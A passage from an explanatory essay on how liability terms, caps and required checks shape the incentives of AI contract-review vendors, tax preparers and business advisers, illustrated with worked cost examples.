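Suppose a missed clause, such as a long automatic renewal, costs the manufacturer $20,000 on average, and the agent misses one in 2% of contracts. A second AI model could reread each contract for $3 and cut the miss rate to 0.5%. A lawyer could then check the relevant passages for $25 and cut it to 0.1%. The vendor will run the second model if it owes the manufacturer more than $200 per missed clause, and will also pay the lawyer if it owes more than $6,250.

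A fixed payment of $10,000 would cover both. It would cost the vendor an expected $10 per contract on top of $28 for the checks, so the price might rise from $40 to $78, still about half what the manufacturer's own staff cost. The manufacturer's expected loss from these clauses would fall from $400 per contract to $10. A fixed sum also avoids an argument about whether the loss counts as indirect, though a court may refuse to enforce one that looks like a penalty. If a bad model update raised the miss rate back to 2%, the vendor would owe about $192,000 in a year, so the yearly cap should be at least that high, which is five times the current yearly fees. The manufacturer keeps the rest of the risk because only it knows which contracts matter most, and it can send those to a lawyer.

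**The wrong tax return.** If a return understates a client's tax by $200,000, the client can face a $40,000 penalty plus interest, and correcting the error might cost another $10,000. Repaying the $200,000 isn't a loss, because the client always owed it. Overpaying can be worse. A client that overpays by $200,000 loses all of it if nobody notices before the deadline for claiming a refund, and the tax authority has little reason to point out the mistake.

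Late or rare discovery weakens liability in the same way as a cap. Suppose an accountant's review costs $1,500 and cuts the chance of an invalid claim from 5% to 1%. If every mistake were found and cost the provider $50,000, the review would save the provider $2,000. If the tax authority examines only one return in ten, the review saves the provider only $200, so the provider skips it. The contract should therefore require the review itself, with a record, and insurance that lasts until the authority can no longer reopen the return. A client interested only in its own costs might not want the review either, since other taxpayers bear the loss from mistakes that nobody finds. American law partly addresses this by penalising paid preparers themselves at least $1,000 for an unreasonable position on a return.

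Making an adviser liable for the outcome of its advice can make the advice worse. Suppose a study for the kitchen-equipment maker finds that entering Poland has a 60% chance of gaining $5 million and a 40% chance of losing $3 million, for an expected gain of $1.8 million. If the adviser had to pay half of any loss, it would expect to pay $600,000, perhaps three times its fee, and it would recommend staying out.

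The adviser can still be held liable for faults that someone can prove, such as invented interviews, arithmetic mistakes or a hidden conflict of interest. If checking the sources costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a fabricated one from 10% to 1%, the check pays for itself when a fabrication would cost the adviser more than about $11,000, so the threat of losing a $200,000 fee should be more than enough incentive. After the Deloitte case, the client would be wise to also ask for the record of the source check. If a well-supported recommendation turns out badly, the loss stays with the company, which chose to enter the market and would have kept the $5 million if the entry had succeeded.
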